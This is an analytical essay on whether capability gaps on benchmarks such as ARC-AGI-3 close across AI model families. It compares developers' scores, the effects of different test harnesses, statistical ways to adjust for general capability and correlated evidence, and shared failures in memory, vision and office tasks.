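Models have also recently improved at learning from practice, a long-standing weakness. Ou tested models on ten successive plays of a board game in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially. But ten plays of one game are much less practice than a person gets from months in a job, and it was in jobs that Mollick expected the lack of lasting memory to hold models back.

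Physical tasks are harder to judge. ARC-AGI-3 includes simple physics, such as gravity and bouncing, but only as changes in a grid of numbers. A perfect score wouldn't show that a model can watch a video and predict where a ball will land or whether a stack of plates is about to fall. Testing whether the model can stack plates requires a robot, and a failure might be caused by the robot's hand rather than the model. Every attempt at a physical task also needs equipment and supervision, whereas trying a text question on ten models costs almost nothing. A short list of known physical failures could therefore mean only that few people have looked for them.

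## Do gaps close in every model family or only in some?

On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that people learn by playing, the gap between models and people closed in three model families within ten weeks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 99.95% on 2 September 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 97.46% on 13 October and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72% on 9 November. Models that five other developers released that autumn scored about 10% or less. But the developer may matter less than it seems, because one of Anthropic's small models scored under 3%.

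### What each pattern would mean

If a gap closes in only one family, the most likely cause is something that one developer did, such as collecting better data or making a targeted fix. If it closes in several families once their models reach about the same general capability, general progress is a better explanation, because otherwise each developer would have had to make the same fix separately. A gap that stays open in every family suggests a shared limit, which could lie in how LLMs learn, as Mitchell thinks, or in the test itself.

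This reasoning works only if the models are about equally capable overall. Suppose every model that scores below 150 on Epoch AI's general index fails a task, and every model that scores above 160 passes it. If one developer's best model scores 165 and another's scores 145, the gap has closed in one family and not in the other, but only because the second developer is behind. Its next model might close the gap without any work on that task.

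### The scores by developer

The table gives a selection of ARC Prize's results for models released since September, in order of their ARC-AGI-2 scores.

| Model | Developer | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.00% |
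| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | DeepSeek | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | Inception | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.17% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |

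The three Claude models scored 97.7%, 72.4% and 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3. That range is almost as wide as the range across the whole table, so being a Claude model doesn't guarantee being able to play the games. General capability predicts the results fairly well. With ARC-AGI-2 scores as a proxy for general capability, the rank correlation with ARC-AGI-3 across these eleven models is 0.85.

The developer seems to make little difference to game scores among models that scored around 61% on ARC-AGI-2. Grok 4.7, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Mercury 3 Preview come from three companies, and all did badly on the games. But it seems to matter a lot among models that scored around 80%, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72% on the games, Inkling 2 Small 3% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 6%. Anthropic may have trained its models more on long interactive tasks, which would fit Epoch AI's finding that Claude models are unusually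 good at agentic work. Alternatively, Inkling and DeepSeek may have learned to solve grid puzzles better than their general ability would suggest. The models may also have used different harnesses.

ARC-AGI-2 does a poor job of distinguishing models near the top of its scale. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on it in July but only 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. In September, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 94.2% on ARC-AGI-2 and 96.37% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-1 is even worse, since Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have identical scores on it.

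Some low-scoring developers are improving quickly. xAI's Grok rose from 0.32% in mid-July to 2.11% in August and 10.05% in September, slightly above OpenAI's result from early July. On ARC-AGI-2, which is a year older, many more developers have caught up. Ten of the 14 developers in ARC Prize's table have a model that scores above 60%, the average human success rate. Thinking Machines rose from 36.5% in July to 81.7% in November. A delay of a few months can therefore look like a lasting difference between families if they are compared on a single date.

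### Which harness produced which score?

The results table doesn't name the harness for each score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* allows both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, which lets a model keep more of its earlier work. For the leading models, Faisal and ARC Prize give enough figures to separate them:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
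| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The best models of the three developers are within 3 points of each other with the adapter, but up to 31 points apart in the Standard harness, where none comes near 97%. Fable 5.2's higher score is inferred to be its score with the adapter, because its Standard score is much lower.

The harness also makes the timing less impressive, because ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, began reporting adapter scores with GPT-6 Astra in September, and that one change helped all three families that autumn. Their improvement in the Standard harness is more informative. OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% in July to 70.3% in November. Anthropic's rose from 30.2% to 81.2% over the same months, although the July figure may be a little low because, as ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains, a short testing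 window allowed only one reasoning setting. Google's rose from 0.37% in March to 49.8% in October. The gap has narrowed in three families under one set of conditions, as the transient view predicts, but it hasn't closed in any of them.

The missing label could matter a great deal for the models with low scores. Suppose Inkling 2 Small's 2.55% came from the Standard harness. The settings that OpenAI changed roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games, and the same increase in log-odds would raise Inkling's score to about 10%. GPT-6 Astra on its low reasoning setting went from 17.5% to 98.0% with the adapter, and that increase in log-odds would raise Inkling's score to about 86%. We would have to run the model to find out which estimate is closer.

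Using one harness for every model doesn't guarantee fairness either. The harness can handicap one developer's models more than another's if it discards something they were trained to rely on. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features the Claude interface already had. ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standardized approach, without provider-specific settings.

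### How to make the comparison fair

A fair comparison matches models on general capability, gives them the same harness and then looks at the differences that remain. A simple version fits

log-odds of success = a + b × general capability + family

The values of a and b are the same for every model, and the last term is how much better or worse one family does than its general capability predicts. If models at a given level usually solve 50% of the tasks and one developer's models solve 80%, their odds of success are 4 to 1 instead of 1 to 1, so the family term is ln 4, or about 1.4. Family terms near zero would mean the gap depends on general capability. A large positive term would be a reason to ask what that developer had done.

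The measure of general capability has to exclude the tests used to measure the gap. Epoch AI's index includes ARC-AGI, so a researcher would need to recalculate it without any ARC test. The comparison also needs several models of different sizes from each family, because one model's result may not be typical of its family. Running every model in both harnesses would also help. If a family's advantage disappeared when the harness changed, the advantage would be in managing memory rather than in working out the games.

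Two studies partly answer this question. Zeng and colleagues tested two developers' July models on the public games with the same elaborate harness. The Claude models reached 99% and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35%, so most of the difference between the families disappeared. However, reruns raised both scores, and a real difference would be hard to see near 100%.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) tested nine combinations of model and reasoning setting from seven model families. Each model had to write its own harness for ARC-AGI-3, try it on five games and revise it twice, without human help. Each combination did this three times. On 20 other games, the resulting harnesses scored anywhere from zero to nearly the maximum, and three of the nine combinations stayed near zero. The rules were the same for every combination, but the scores depended on skill at both playing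 the games and programming a harness, so a low score could reflect a weakness in either.

When they evaluated one unchanged harness ten times, the scores had a standard deviation of 4 points. If that is typical, two models that each take the test once must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 5.5's lead of about 70 points over Inkling 2 Small is far too large to be explained by this variation between runs, but the 7-point gap between Grok 4.7 and Claude Haiku 5.5 might be.

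### Why families aren't independent

Three developers closing the same gap is weaker evidence of general progress than it would be if they worked independently, because they share data and methods. All of them train on much the same public web, so when people discuss a famous failure online, the answer may end up in every later model's training data. Some developers train models on the outputs of other companies' models, which can pass on both skills and mistakes. Researchers change employers and take methods with them, and a published technique can reach the whole industry within months.

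Developers also aim at the same tests. ARC Prize noted at the end of 2025 that OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all reported ARC-AGI scores on their model cards, the documents that accompany a release. A shared target could explain why a gap closed in several families at once. But a shared target isn't enough by itself to close a gap, since xAI's Grok 4.7 still did badly on ARC-AGI-3.

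Harnesses spread the same way. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) notes that all three winners of the 2026 contest's second milestone prize built on one open-source harness, the Duck. Frieder's entry, which scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, used an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family and ran in the software behind OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The score is a good one from a fourth family, but since the entry relied on OpenAI's software, it would be odd to count it as an independent success for Alibaba.

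Statisticians have a formula for how much several related results are worth. If n results all have a correlation of r with one another, their average is as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three families are worth 1.5 independent families, and ten are worth only 1.8. Adding more developers could never bring the number above 2. Nobody knows the true correlation for a question like this, so 0.5 is only an illustration.

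Model families share data, methods and targets, so their improving together is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. A lasting difference between them is more interesting, because these shared influences should make the families more alike. If Thinking Machines' models still lagged on ARC-AGI-3 after a comparison with matched capability and harnesses, something specific would have to explain the lag.

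### Do different developers' models make the same mistakes?

Two model families can have the same gap for different reasons, in which case one improvement may not close both. Comparing their wrong answers is a way to check, if we account for chance agreement. Every model that failed the car-wash question gave the same wrong answer, but the question had only two possible answers, so they had to agree. Even with five options, two models that both miss a question and guess at random among the four wrong answers would agree 25% of the time.

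In an experiment by Lencevicius, models from two developers failed at the same point. In each episode, the model learned a fact, took some routine steps and then needed the fact to choose among ten options. One harness kept the full history and another dropped the oldest turns. When the second harness had dropped the fact but the model could look it up again, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each succeeded in all 200 episodes. When the model couldn't look it up, Luna succeeded in 15 out of 200 and Haiku in none.

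Luna and Haiku made quite different mistakes. Over 400 episodes without the fact, including some where the model had to derive it from clues, Luna chose an option in 387, and Haiku never chose one. A researcher who compared only the answers would miss that these mistakes had the same cause. That cause was in the harness rather than the models, since both models succeeded almost every time with the full history. So a gap that appears in every family can come from a setup they all share.

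Lencevicius tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four ARC-AGI-3 games and found a 63-point difference between the Standard harness and the adapter. Summarizing old turns instead of dropping them, while still inviting the model to take notes, recovered 86% of that difference without preserving the model's private reasoning. The exact share is uncertain because each configuration was run only once per game, but the result suggests that lost history held back Google's models as well as OpenAI's.

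An earlier comparison found the opposite pattern, with similar scores but different faults. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize wrote out a correct strategy for each public game and had two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, compare it with the models' recorded reasoning. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt on the results. Opus "compressed its observations into a confident but wrong theory", while GPT-5.5 had trouble forming a compact theory at all. Opus might need to test its ideas more, and GPT-5.5 to form them sooner. Both agents came from the same two developers as the models, so it would be worth having people check a sample of the analysis.

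### Pictures and office work

Visual perception is the other weakness that has been tested in several model families, though with different tests. On the Wechsler intelligence test, the 2024 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all scored below the human average in perceptual reasoning, and Claude was the first to improve. Since then, Gemini has become nearly as good at algebra in pictures as in words, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still failed most of *An Exam for Active Observers* in July 2026. On *TuringSpace*, every model tested did worse than people, including the best one, GPT-6 Astra.

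These results fit a limit shared across model families better than the ARC-AGI-3 results do, but they can't show which family is ahead or how fast each is improving. An algebra puzzle drawn in a picture is also a much narrower test than a scene that changes during the task. To track the weakness properly, researchers would have to give the same visual tasks to successive models from all three developers, with a text version of each task to show how much of the difficulty comes from the picture.

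Office work is another gap that at least two developers haven't closed. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its general index. But that standard is much higher than the ability of an average adult, so the shared shortfall needn't be a weakness peculiar to AI.
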